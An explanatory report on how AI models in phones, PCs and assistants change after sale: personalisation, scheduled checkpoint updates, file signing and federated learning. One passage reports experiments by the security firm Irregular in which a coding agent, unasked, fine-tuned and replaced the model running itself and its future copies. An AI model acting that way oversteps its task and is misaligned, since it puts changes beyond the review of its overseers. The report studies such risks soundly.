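# How AI models in consumer products change after release: on-device personalisation, scheduled retraining and self-modification

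## What can change in an AI product after it is sold

Phones, computers, cars and online assistants contain artificial intelligence models, which are programs that turn an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output using millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted based on examples. These products often behave differently a few months after purchase. A phone may start to recognise its owner with a new beard, or an assistant may give curter answers than it did the week before. Sometimes the model has learned, but often it is exactly the same and something around it has changed, though people tend to say the AI "is learning" in both cases. Which of these happened affects who checked the change beforehand and whether anyone can undo it.

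### Weights, training and the frozen model

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In a toy example from Krishnamurthy (2026), *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a model choosing among three words to follow "The dog chased" gives "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099.

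Suppose the text actually continues with "ball". The training program computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the prediction was. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, here −ln 0.242, or about 1.42; a model that was certain of "ball" would have a loss of zero. The program then works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, g. One step of gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

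θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The toy case can be worked out by hand by treating the three raw scores behind the probabilities (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1) as the weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single step raises "ball" from 24 to 38 per cent and lowers "cat" from 66 to 51 per cent. Real models train on trillions of tokens, and each step changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, so further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

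A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. Makers normally release a checkpoint as a frozen model, meaning its weights stay fixed while people use it. The weights determine the model's reply to a user, but producing that reply involves no gradient step, so the weights don't change. According to Krishnamurthy, providers of large language models do further training centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each conversation.

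A frozen model becomes outdated, since one that finished training in January contains no information about events in March. Makers accept this largely because of testing. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The evaluation applies to the model people use only because that model is identical to the one tested. (The Initiative concedes that outsiders can see little of how often companies replace one version with another.) In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the expense and paperwork attached to a released checkpoint, which gathers a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of these refer to one exact set of numbers, and the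 work has to be repeated if those numbers change. Their own method writes new facts into a model while keeping the original file exactly recoverable, but they do not claim that the old tests are valid for the updated model.

### The parts that can change

The base weights are the large set of numbers that the maker trained. They change when the maker replaces one checkpoint, or saved version, with another, and on a phone this can happen in an ordinary system update. applech2 (2026), a Japanese Apple news site, reported that iOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, included a new version of the language model that runs on the iPhone itself. iOS 27 included another. Apple advises app developers to retest their prompts with each new version, because the model changes when the owner updates the phone.

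An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a frozen model to specialise it. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large square tables of weights. LoRA leaves such a table, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and A eight numbers wide together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. An app developer might train an adapter to teach a phone's built-in model a task specific to the app, as Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes. An adapter fits only the base weights it was trained for. In the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's forum, a developer asked about retraining custom adapters for the new system and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27.

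Much of what looks like learning in an assistant is stored context: notes, past chats, documents or settings that the product gives its model as input, without changing the model's weights. ChatGPT's memory, for example, can draw on saved memories, earlier conversations, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Stored context can also include lessons from earlier tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a report from The Memory Company, describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose successes, failures and corrections are saved as written rules in an external store. The agent's success rate rose as the store filled, although the model's weights did not change. Without the store, the same model's success rate stayed flat.

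Face recognition compares each new reading with a user template, a stored numerical description of one person. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes how Face ID updates its template. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new description of the face, if its quality is good enough, for a limited number of further matches. If the phone fails to recognise a face but comes close, and the user immediately enters the passcode, it captures the face again and adds the result to the template. The added data expires after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it, and resetting Face ID deletes it. All of this happens inside a protected area of the device's chip. The template grows with use, but Apple trained the networks that compare faces beforehand, on over a billion images.

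The maker can also change the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. Anthropic periodically edits the one in its Claude apps for web, desktop and mobile. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that these edits do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Two people using the same model weights on the same day can therefore get somewhat different behaviour.

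A filter is a separate check, often a smaller model, that inspects requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. It retrained the filter in August 2026, and diversions fell by about 85 per cent in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Someone who asked about a blood test before and after the change could have received answers from two different models without choosing either.

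The last part is the surrounding code, the ordinary software that chooses the model's input and settings and handles its output. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude seem forgetful, because once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and broader tests later showed that this line lowered scores by 3 per cent. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The API was unaffected throughout, which is good evidence that the weights were not the cause, and Willison (2026),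 a software developer who comments on language models, drew the same conclusion. Users had noticed a real change but could not tell which part of the product had caused it.

### Three kinds of change

These cases differ in what changes, where the change is computed, what triggers it, and who approves it before use. Those differences distinguish them better than the word "learning" does. On-device personalisation adapts a product to one user with data that stays on that user's device, whether or not any weights change. In scheduled retraining, the maker trains a new checkpoint, tests it and sends it out as an update, at intervals ranging from a few hours to a year. In self-modification, a system changes its own weights or those of the model that will run it next. Self-modification is autonomous when the system starts the change and puts it into use without human authorisation.

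| | What changes | Where it is computed | What triggers it | Who approves it before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device personalisation | Stored context, a user template or a small set of weights, for one user | The user's device | Ordinary use | The maker approves the rule in advance; usually nobody reviews each change |
| Scheduled retraining | Base weights, an adapter or a filter, usually for many users | The maker's servers | A timetable, new data or a fault | The maker, through a release decision or automatic checks that its staff set up |
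| Autonomous self-modification | The system's own weights, or its successor's | Wherever the system can reach the weights and training software | A step the system takes during some task | Nobody |

Some products fit partly into more than one row. ChatGPT's memory personalises the product, but not on the device, because OpenAI holds the data on its own systems. The Oxford initiative's imaginary "CodeBot", a programming assistant whose weights change every time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, is harder to classify. Its maker has authorised the process, but nobody has checked the individual changes. Apple has also approved the rule for updating Face ID templates rather than each update, but that rule limits the effect to one person's stored data and makes additions expire. A rule that lets weights change for every user has no such limits, so approving it gives less assurance about the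 product. According to the Oxford essay, from January 2026, continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for the most advanced models.

Two pieces of research on self-modification also differ in whether the change was authorised. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a model do this at the researchers' request. In one test, they gave the model a damaged copy of itself to repair, according to a summary by Downes (2026), who writes a newsletter on online learning. In controlled experiments by the security company Irregular, a coding agent with a routine maintenance task fine-tuned (trained further) and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. Nobody had instructed it to train or deploy anything, according to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. This case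 comes close to the bottom row of the table.

### One nickname, three causes

Consider a user, Margaret, whose assistant one morning greets her as "Mags".

Most likely, Margaret once mentioned the nickname, the product saved it as a note, and the software now adds "prefers Mags" to the model's input before each reply. If the note is stored on her phone, this is on-device personalisation. ChatGPT can do the same with notes stored on a server.

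Another possibility is that the maker has released a new checkpoint. Margaret had signed her messages "Mags" for months and the old model ignored it, but the new one follows such cues more closely. The new weights need not contain her nickname. It could in principle have entered the training data, since OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. But a checkpoint shared by millions of people is poorly suited to storing one person's name.

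The remaining possibility is that the assistant trained itself without anyone's permission. It would have used its access to its weights and to training software to run some gradient steps on Margaret's messages, then saved the result and loaded it for the next session. This method is less dependable than it sounds. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which trained models of the Qwen3 family on twenty facts in sequence, reports that a model recites a newly trained fact more easily than it uses it. An assistant might state Margaret's nickname when asked but not use it to greet her.

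Margaret sees the same four-letter nickname each time, so she would have to intervene to find the cause. If she deletes the note and the nickname disappears, the note was responsible. The test needs care because in ChatGPT a saved memory survives the deletion of the chat it came from, and the product may also draw on the name on her account. An engineer with access to the files could compare the weights with the maker's releases. They would match the old release if a note was the cause, a newer one after an update, and none if the assistant had trained itself.

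The remedies differ too. Deleting a note removes one fact, while going back to an earlier checkpoint undoes every change made since, including useful ones. The Oxford initiative points out that nobody can yet reliably remove a single learned pattern from a model's weights.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

An unsupervised change is a change to a model in use that no person approved. The term is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which means training on examples that no one has labelled with correct answers. Next-token prediction needs no such labels because the next word is already in the text. Engineers still choose the text, start the training and decide whether to release the result, so people can be in charge at every stage of unsupervised learning. An agent that secretly fine-tuned itself on labelled examples, however, would be using supervised learning to make an unsupervised change.

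A person can also change an AI product without authorisation. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Whoever edited the prompt had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. On this account, the change was deliberate and did not involve Grok's weights.

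### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Behaviour alone rarely reveals its cause, so claims about how products change rest on other records, which vary in what they can prove. Makers' documents are the best guide to what a company intends a product to do and which controls it offers, but they don't measure what the product does. Production reports, in which engineers describe systems they have run for real users, add numbers and working detail, though companies choose which systems to write about. Laws and product approvals set out what a maker may change without asking again, but don't show what it has changed. Theory can explain why new training damages old abilities, but does not predict how much a given phone or chatbot will lose. Controlled experiments can prove that a model is capable of altering weights under stated conditions, without showing whether any product on sale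 meets them. Outside tests and incident reports come nearest to what users experience. A tester can show that answers changed between two dates, but seldom has enough access to tell whether the weights, the prompt or the code was responsible.

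## Makers' documents: the model updates phones and computers receive

In 2026, Apple sent two new language models to its phones, tablets and computers. iPhones received them with iOS 26.4 and iOS 27. Apple told developers about the first in February and released the second in mid-September. *Foundation Models updates*, Apple's running list of changes for app developers, describes the 26.4 model as better at following instructions and using software tools. In the same month, Apple listed a change to the filter around the model, meant to make it block fewer harmless requests. If an owner's phone began to answer differently that spring, the cause could have been the new model, the changed filter or both.

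### What Apple changed

Apple's own evaluation gives an idea of why it wants developers to retest their prompts and, if necessary, to maintain a different prompt for each version. Graders working for Apple compared replies from AFM 3 Core, the smaller of the on-device models introduced for iOS 27, with replies from its 2025 predecessor. They preferred the new model on 45.6 per cent of prompts and the old one on 23.3 per cent, Apple reports, which leaves about 31 per cent without a preference. The new model was clearly better overall. But on nearly a quarter of the prompts the graders liked the old replies more, and a developer whose app relies on prompts of that sort could reasonably see the update as a fault. (Apple published the comparison in June, while it was still working on the models, so the released version may score differently.)

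AFM 3 Core has about 3 billion weights. It is one of the five models in Apple's third generation, which the company developed with Google. Three of the five run on servers. The other on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights and runs only on Apple's most capable hardware.

Twenty billion weights would take up too much of a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in flash storage. When a prompt arrives, a small part of the network processes it and selects some blocks of weights, which Apple calls experts. The phone copies these into working memory next to the weights that every request uses. It then runs the combination like an ordinary model of 1 to 4 billion weights, and repeats the selection from time to time during the answer. Two requests may therefore use different weights even though the stored model has not changed.

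The new models also need more space. Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, now takes up to 14 GB on recent high-end devices. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, gives the earlier requirement as 8 GB, which still applies to other iPhones. Apple warns that the total may rise temporarily around a software update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones.

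Apple lists the training data for these models as public information, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, data from dedicated studies and synthetic (computer-generated) data. It says it does not use its customers' private personal data or their interactions to train its foundation models. If so, an iPhone owner's corrections and complaints to Siri do not become training examples for next year's model. Apple also says user feedback helps it improve its AI tools, but engineers can use feedback to decide what to fix without adding it to the training data. Apple's statement about private data covers only foundation models. Face templates and keyboard suggestions adapt to the device's owner through separate processes on the device.

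### What an iPhone owner can refuse

Apple makes the new features available automatically, in supported languages and regions, once the owner of an eligible device installs a version 27 system. An owner who prefers the previous model can put off the update, but will also miss its other changes.

UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), a help page last checked in late August, describes a single switch that, before iOS 27, turned the features off and removed the models from storage. Dormann (2026), a security researcher, reported on 15 September that iOS 27 no longer has this switch and that upgrading turns the features back on for people who had disabled them. Owners can still block individual features under Screen Time, the part of the settings intended mainly for parental controls. They can also choose "Siri Classic" over the new Siri, though Dormann could not work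 out how much AI this removed, because none of the related settings changed. McClure's *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?* (November 2026) describes disabling Apple Intelligence as more complicated than before but still a worthwhile way to recover space.

Organisations that manage many devices can likewise turn off individual features but cannot restrict Apple Intelligence to the models on the device, according to an Apple product manager's reply in the developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management*. All of these settings let people use less of the new model, but none brings back an earlier one.

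### Why developers lost their adapters

Apple suggested that developers train an adapter for its built-in model on 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies for a basic task and over 5,000 for a complex one. It expected them to test the result for quality and safety. Each adapter took up about 160 MB. Developers were supposed to keep their adapters on a server, from which each phone would download the one that matched its built-in model.

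The match mattered because an adapter's two thin tables, B and A, correct a specific table of base weights, W. If Apple replaces W with a new table, W′, adding the old correction gives W′ + BA, weights that nobody has trained or tested. They might work, but the adapter might also correct errors that the new model doesn't make. If the new table has different dimensions, the phone cannot do the addition.

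Apple therefore asked developers to train a separate adapter for every version of its training toolkit. It withdrew two trial versions, the second of which it had issued because the base model had changed, and then settled on version 26.0.0 for all of iOS 26. This is a little puzzling, since the model changed again in 26.4 and Apple does not explain on the toolkit page whether earlier adapters still worked with it. In June 2026, an Apple employee writing in *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirmed the end of adapter support but gave no reason.

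The new hardware split may have contributed. Devices running iOS 27 use one of two quite different on-device models, so developers would have needed more adapters. The larger model also keeps swapping blocks of weights in and out of memory, so Apple would have needed a more complicated way to attach them. Apple now lets apps use other language models, including ones that run on the device. A developer who does this has to supply a whole model instead of a 160 MB adapter, but also decides when its weights change.

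### Android phones: updates in the background

Google can update Gemini Nano, its small language model for phones, without releasing a new version of Android. A system service called AICore stores the model, runs it for apps and updates it in the background. Gaymond, a speaker at a 2026 conference, compared AICore to a managed cloud service, according to notes published by AI Engineer. The app developer provides a feature and a prompt, while AICore gets the model onto the phone. Apps share a single copy, so one update can change the behaviour of several apps whose own code hasn't changed.

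Google used to distribute AICore through the Play Store as a standard app, but now updates it as part of Android's System Services, according to Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services*.

According to Google's help page *About Android AICore*, a phone keeps both the old and new models for up to three days after an update. If the new model runs into an error, the phone can return to the old one immediately instead of downloading gigabytes again. The system deletes the old model once it determines that the update is stable. Google doesn't define an error. It is easy for software to detect that a model has failed to load, but hard to detect that it writes slightly worse summaries. The page also mentions no way for owners to restore the old model themselves.

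9to5Google (2026) reported in April that the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, was due on new flagship phones later in 2026. Google let developers prepare with Gemma 4, a related model, and promised that code written for it would work automatically on phones with Nano 4. That promise covers software compatibility, but the same prompt may still produce a different answer.

Some Samsung phones receive Google's model by the same route. In 2024 Google listed the Galaxy S24 series and its own Pixel 8 phones as devices that ran Gemini Nano through AICore, which kept the model up to date. The list does not cover models that Samsung might deliver itself.

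### Windows: a new version most months

Of these companies, Microsoft publishes the most detailed version history. Its on-device models run on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a separate processor for AI work. Microsoft still uses the Copilot+ name in its update notes, but Giret (2026) reports in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that the company is phasing it out. The models include Phi Silica, a language model, and others that generate or edit images. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes them as parts of Windows that the company updates separately through Windows Update.

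Microsoft lists twelve releases of Phi Silica between 25 April 2025 and 30 April 2026 for computers with Qualcomm chips on the main editions of Windows 11. Most came about a month apart. The version a computer receives also depends on its edition of Windows, so two fully updated laptops could be running different versions on the same day. On 30 April 2026, computers with the 24H2 and 25H2 editions received version 1.2604.515.0, while those with the newer 26H1 edition received 1.2603.373.0, which the others had received in March.

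According to Microsoft's *KB5096568* (2026), Windows automatically downloads and installs the May release, version 1.2605.856.0, which replaces the April version. The owner can find the version number under Settings > Windows Update > Update history. Microsoft describes the contents only as "improvements" and gives no instructions for returning to the April version. A new version number does not prove that the model's weights changed, because each component also contains the software that runs the model and adapts it to the chip.

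In January, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) said that these computers had been receiving new models, which most owners would never notice unless they checked version numbers. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* found that Microsoft's release list had 62 entries for Phi Silica by August. Microsoft makes a separate entry for each type of chip, so these are not 62 successive models.

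Of the nine components on the list, owners can remove only the one that generates images, and only since late July 2026. They can also block individual apps from using the local models. But there is no switch for semantic analysis, which helps Windows search by meaning. Notebookcheck could not find out whether a later update would reinstall a removed component. This matters because Microsoft released another version of the image generator in August, and Microsoft's *KB5124884* (2026) describes its installation as automatic.

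### Smart speakers: a version number for the device

Amazon's Echo speakers update themselves over Wi-Fi, according to Asurion, a company that sells device protection plans. An owner who doesn't want to wait can say "Check for software updates", according to Amazon's *Update the Software on Your Echo Device*. Owners can also compare the version shown in the Alexa app with a list on Amazon's website. Amazon promises at least four years of security updates for Echo speakers it sold new on its US site.

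These version numbers identify the software on the speaker. Much of the work of understanding and answering a request happens on Amazon's servers, where the company can replace a model without updating the speaker. The version number may therefore stay the same when Alexa's manner changes.

| Product | Model | Update route | Published version number | Owner's power to refuse or go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
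| Apple phones, tablets and computers | AFM 3 Core or Core Advanced | Operating system update | The system's version, such as iOS 27 | Can postpone the whole system update or block features; no return to the old model within the new system |
| Google Pixel phones | Gemini Nano | AICore, in the background | A generation name, such as Nano 4; AICore has a separate number | The phone can revert after an error for up to three days; Google describes no control for the owner |
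| Samsung Galaxy S24 (2024) | Gemini Nano | AICore | As for Pixel phones | As for Pixel phones |
| Copilot+ PCs | Phi Silica and several image models | Windows Update, in most months | A number for each component, such as 1.2605.856.0 | Can block apps and remove the image generator; no published route back to an earlier Phi Silica |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa or Alexa+, partly on servers | Automatic, over Wi-Fi | The speaker's software version | Can ask for an update early; the version number does not identify the server's model |

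### How a device protects a model file

Makers send model files of several gigabytes to millions of devices, which store them for months. Someone who altered a file could change what an assistant writes or which messages a phone marks as scams. Makers use several layers of protection against this, most of them developed for operating systems long before phones contained language models.

The maker first puts the file, F, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, H(F), that changes completely if even one weight changes. The maker then signs H(F) with a secret key and sends the signature with the file. The device calculates the hash of the file it receives and uses the maker's public key, already stored on it, to check that the signature matches. Only someone with the secret key could have produced a valid signature, so a match means the file came from the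 maker and nobody has altered it since.

The best evidence that Macs check Apple's model files before using them comes from a Mac specialist outside Apple. *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) examines the log a Mac kept while starting up under macOS 15.5. Apple packs the files for its AI features into sealed disk images called cryptexes. The Mac loaded 23 of them, totalling 7.2 GB, including one that held security certificates and no model. For the image behind a feature that makes text more concise, the log records that macOS validated the contents against a signed list, attached the image to the file system and then checked its root hash. To compute this number, the system divides the data into blocks (here 11,264 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or about 46 MB), hashes each block, and repeatedly combines and hashes the results until one number is left,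 so altering any block changes the root hash. The log also described the check as required, so a Mac should refuse to load an altered file.

An attacker who controlled the operating system could skip its signature checks. Verified boot guards against this by starting from code that is built into the chip and cannot be rewritten. That code checks the next program to run, which checks the one after it, until the operating system has started. On the Mac in question, the AI images came near the end of this sequence, about five seconds after the system's own images. Windows computers have a comparable mechanism called Secure Boot, which itself needs maintenance. *Win Update KB5067036 Windows 11 Cumulative Update Preview build 26100.7019 (24H2)* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft notice warning that the certificates Secure Boot uses would begin to expire in June 2026 on most Windows devices. The claim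 that Secure Boot and its Android equivalent extend to the model files is an inference from how these systems generally work.

Read-only storage keeps the file as it was when the device checked it. A cryptex is sealed, so writing to it would break the seal, and the Mac would reject it at the next start. For the other devices, this is also an inference. If a system checks its model file against the maker's signature, daily use cannot rewrite that file, so anything the device learns about its owner has to be stored somewhere else, such as in a note, a template or a separate set of weights. The check does not rule out changes to the copy in working memory, but those would disappear when the device restarted.

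Signatures do not prevent a downgrade, because an old model's signature is still valid. An attacker who knew of a weakness in an old version could try to reinstall it. Devices generally guard against this by recording the lowest version they will accept, or by asking the maker's server to approve each installation. None of the companies' update notes discussed here describes such a rule for model files, so it is again an inference that they are protected this way. The rule would also have to allow exceptions, because Google's three-day fallback is itself a downgrade, which the company permits for a particular reason.

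The last protection is staged release, in which a maker sends an update to a small share of devices, looks for faults and then sends it to the rest. Microsoft does this with Windows features. According to Notebookcheck, it began gradually releasing an option to remove the image generator on 28 July 2026, then made the option available to all eligible computers with the 24H2 and 25H2 editions on 11 August. That option was a Windows feature, not a set of model weights. Staged release of models would be ordinary practice, but the update notes for Phi Silica give one release date for each version and do not mention stages.

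Apple also hosts large files for app developers, through the kind of service that previously delivered adapters. In August 2026, a developer considering this service asked on Apple's forum how it protected the files. In the post, *Security architecture and asset protection for Apple-hosted Background Assets*, the developer wrote that the public documentation mentioned only HTTPS, the encryption that web browsers use. HTTPS protects a file on its way to the phone but not afterwards.

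### What outsiders can check

Devices do not always behave as the stated policy suggests. The Wisconsin help page said that turning off Apple Intelligence deleted its models. But in *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence*, an undated post on Apple's support forum, a Mac owner who had turned off every option still found about 6 GB of model files. The page and the post may describe different versions of the system. The owner could at least see the files' names, sizes and locations.

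Anyone with a little technical skill can repeat this inspection and compare the results over time. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) did so on macOS 26.2 and found 28 images, up from 23. Ten were new, including ones for drafting replies in Messages and suggesting items from recipes, and five were gone. One of the missing images had "language safety guardrail" in its name. The names alone don't show whether Apple dropped that filter, replaced it or moved it into another file.

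Hashes could take the comparison further. If two people's phones hold model files with the same hash, the files contain the same weights, so neither phone has trained its copy on its owner. But the weights don't list the texts they were trained on, and the signature on the file proves only who released it. The files therefore can't confirm Apple's statement that it keeps customers' interactions out of training. An auditor would need access to the training data and to the records of how Apple collected it.

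## Production reports: learning that happens on the device

A phone can adapt to its owner without changing the model files its maker installed, because it stores what it learns separately. Most of the public evidence about this comes from engineers at Apple and Google, who have described systems that ran on customers' devices.

### What a device stores about its owner

Face ID adds new descriptions of its owner's face after some unlocks and keeps them until they expire or the owner resets it. The phone discards the images, and the descriptions never leave the device, even in a backup, according to Apple. A failed match followed by the correct passcode is especially useful for updating the descriptions, because the passcode indicates that the face it failed to recognise, perhaps because of a new beard, belonged to the owner (or to someone who knows the passcode). After an ordinary successful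 match, the phone has no independent confirmation that the match was correct.

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, adapts to what the phone's owner types and dictates. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* describes a setting called "Personalize for you", which saves recordings and transcripts on the phone to improve recognition for that person. Google doesn't say there whether the keyboard also trains a personal set of weights. The owner can use "Delete learned words and data" to clear everything Gboard has saved on the phone. A separate setting, "Improve for everyone", concerns the models that all users share, and deleting the phone's data can't remove what a shared model has already learned from it.

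Voice enrolment, which lets an assistant recognise its owner's voice, generally works like Face ID. The owner speaks a few set phrases and the software stores a numerical description of the voice. That description changes when the owner repeats the enrolment or, in some systems, when a later recording matches well. Deleting the voice profile resets it.

Apple's Photos app groups pictures that seem to show the same person, and the owner can add names. From these the app builds a record of important people, frequent places and past trips, which Apple describes as private to the device. New pictures and names change the record. If a group is wrong, the owner can remove pictures from it or merge it with another, which is closer to editing stored data than to retraining a network.

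### How Apple tuned its personalisation

Speech recognition on a phone needs settings for how much weight to give stored data, such as a surname in the owner's contacts. Apple's system had about 30 settings of this kind, and *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) explains how the company chose their values without collecting the underlying data. Apple's server sent out different combinations of settings. Each phone tried them on examples it had stored and sent back only the scores, which the server used to choose the next combinations. Phones took part only if their owners had opted in, and only while idle, plugged in and on an unmetered connection. When an owner opted out, the phone deleted its stored examples.

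The method needs correct answers to score against. For news headlines in Apple's Stocks app these were easy to get, because a reader either tapped a headline or didn't. Apple tuned six settings this way, and the error in predicting taps fell by 86 per cent. In a live test, daily article views rose by 1.98 per cent, but time spent in the app did not measurably change. In a second trial, Apple tuned 11 settings and counted an article as a success only if the reader stayed for a minimum number of seconds. The prediction error fell by only 23 per cent, but views rose by 1.87 per cent, almost as much as before, and time in the app rose by 0.90 per cent. The drop in error on stored examples was evidently a poor guide to what readers would do.

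Speech was harder because a phone has no correct transcript to check its own against. Users correct some transcripts, but only when they notice a mistake and choose to fix it. Apple instead estimated the error rate from the recogniser's confidence in each word. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three words would average 0.8, giving an estimated error rate of 20 per cent before a small correction. On 3,654 requests that people had also transcribed, the estimate was 12.1 per cent and the true rate was 12.0 per cent.

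Apple then checked 1,504 requests in which the owner's personal vocabulary had changed the transcript. Personalisation had reduced the word error rate on these requests from 24.4 to 20.1 per cent, a worthwhile gain, though such requests made up only about 4 per cent of those to the assistant. Apple was clearly using the system in 2021, but these results don't show that Siri still depends on it in iOS 27.

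### A round of federated learning

Unlike Apple's tuning, federated learning changes a model's weights, using updates computed on the devices of the many people who share the model. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built to do this on tens of millions of Android phones.

Training proceeds in rounds. A phone signals that it is available only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it stops taking part if any of these conditions no longer holds. Tens of thousands of phones may be available at once. The server selects a few hundred and sends them the current checkpoint with training instructions.

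Each phone runs gradient steps on examples it has stored, such as sentences its owner has typed, and then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get its update, Δ. It sends Δ to the server, keeps the text on the device, and deletes its temporary files. Its owner later receives the same averaged model as everyone else, not a personal one. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round.

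In the original method, federated averaging, phones with more examples have more influence. If phone k has n_k examples and sends the update Δ_k, the server calculates:

θ_new = θ_old + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Suppose two phones have 100 and 300 examples, and their updates to one weight are +0.4 and −0.2. The average is (100 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.2) / 400, or −0.05. The shared weight falls slightly, although the first phone's update alone would have raised it.

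An update can still reveal something about the text behind it, so Google added further protections to the keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes them. The first, clipping, limits the overall length of an update, ‖Δ‖. If the length exceeds a limit C, the phone multiplies the update by C/‖Δ‖ before sending it. Google used a limit of 5 for British English, so the phone would halve an update of length 10.

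Clipping limits how far one phone can move the model, but a weighted average would still count a phone with many examples more heavily. Google's private method therefore averages the clipped updates equally. For the two phones above, equal averaging changes the weight by +0.1 instead of −0.05, assuming neither update needs clipping.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. The phones add random numbers that cancel out in the total. With two phones, one might send 0.4 + 7.1 = 7.5 and the other −0.2 − 7.1 = −7.3. Neither number reveals much alone, but they still add up to 0.2, the sum of the original updates. The real protocol uses whole numbers and many more phones. By 2023, Google had applied it to only two of its more than twenty privately trained keyboard models, and found that it slowed training noticeably.

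The server also adds random noise to the combined update. For these models, the typical size of the noise on each weight was seven times C, well above the most a single phone could contribute. The model can still learn because every round included at least 6,500 phones, and changes shared by many phones add up.

Together, clipping and noise provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on one phone's data. For any set S of possible models:

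P(model is in S, with the phone's data) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. For the British English model that ranks candidate words, ε was 9.01 and δ was 10⁻¹⁰. Since e^9.01 is about 8,200, the formula would allow some outcomes to be about 8,200 times as likely with the phone's data as without it. This is a loose guarantee, but it describes the worst case, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. Google mostly reports a related measure, ρ, for which lower is also better. The same model had a ρ of 0.89.

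After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the model is ready for testing. Some phones can score it on examples they held back from training. Google then runs an A/B test, giving the old and new models to separate groups of users and comparing how they type, before deciding whether to release the new one.

### What Google's keyboard gained

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), by Hard and colleagues at Google, describes an early test in which federated training produced better next-word suggestions than training on a server, largely because phones held better examples of real typing. The paper is now mainly of historical interest. According to *PPML Series #3* (2021), a blog summary of the work, the training covered 3,000 rounds, 1.5 million devices and 600 million sentences.

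According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google introduced formal privacy guarantees in 2022 and has since replaced the models that lacked them. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data combined federated learning with differential privacy.

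The size of the benefit depended on what the new model replaced. In several European languages, Gboard had used n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. Xu and colleagues report that replacing these with a privately trained neural network improved the accuracy of next-word predictions by 12.5 per cent in German and 7.7 per cent in British English. In US English, where Gboard already had a neural network without a formal privacy guarantee, the new model added that guarantee but barely changed performance. Accuracy rose by 0.1 per cent, and users picked its suggestions slightly less often.

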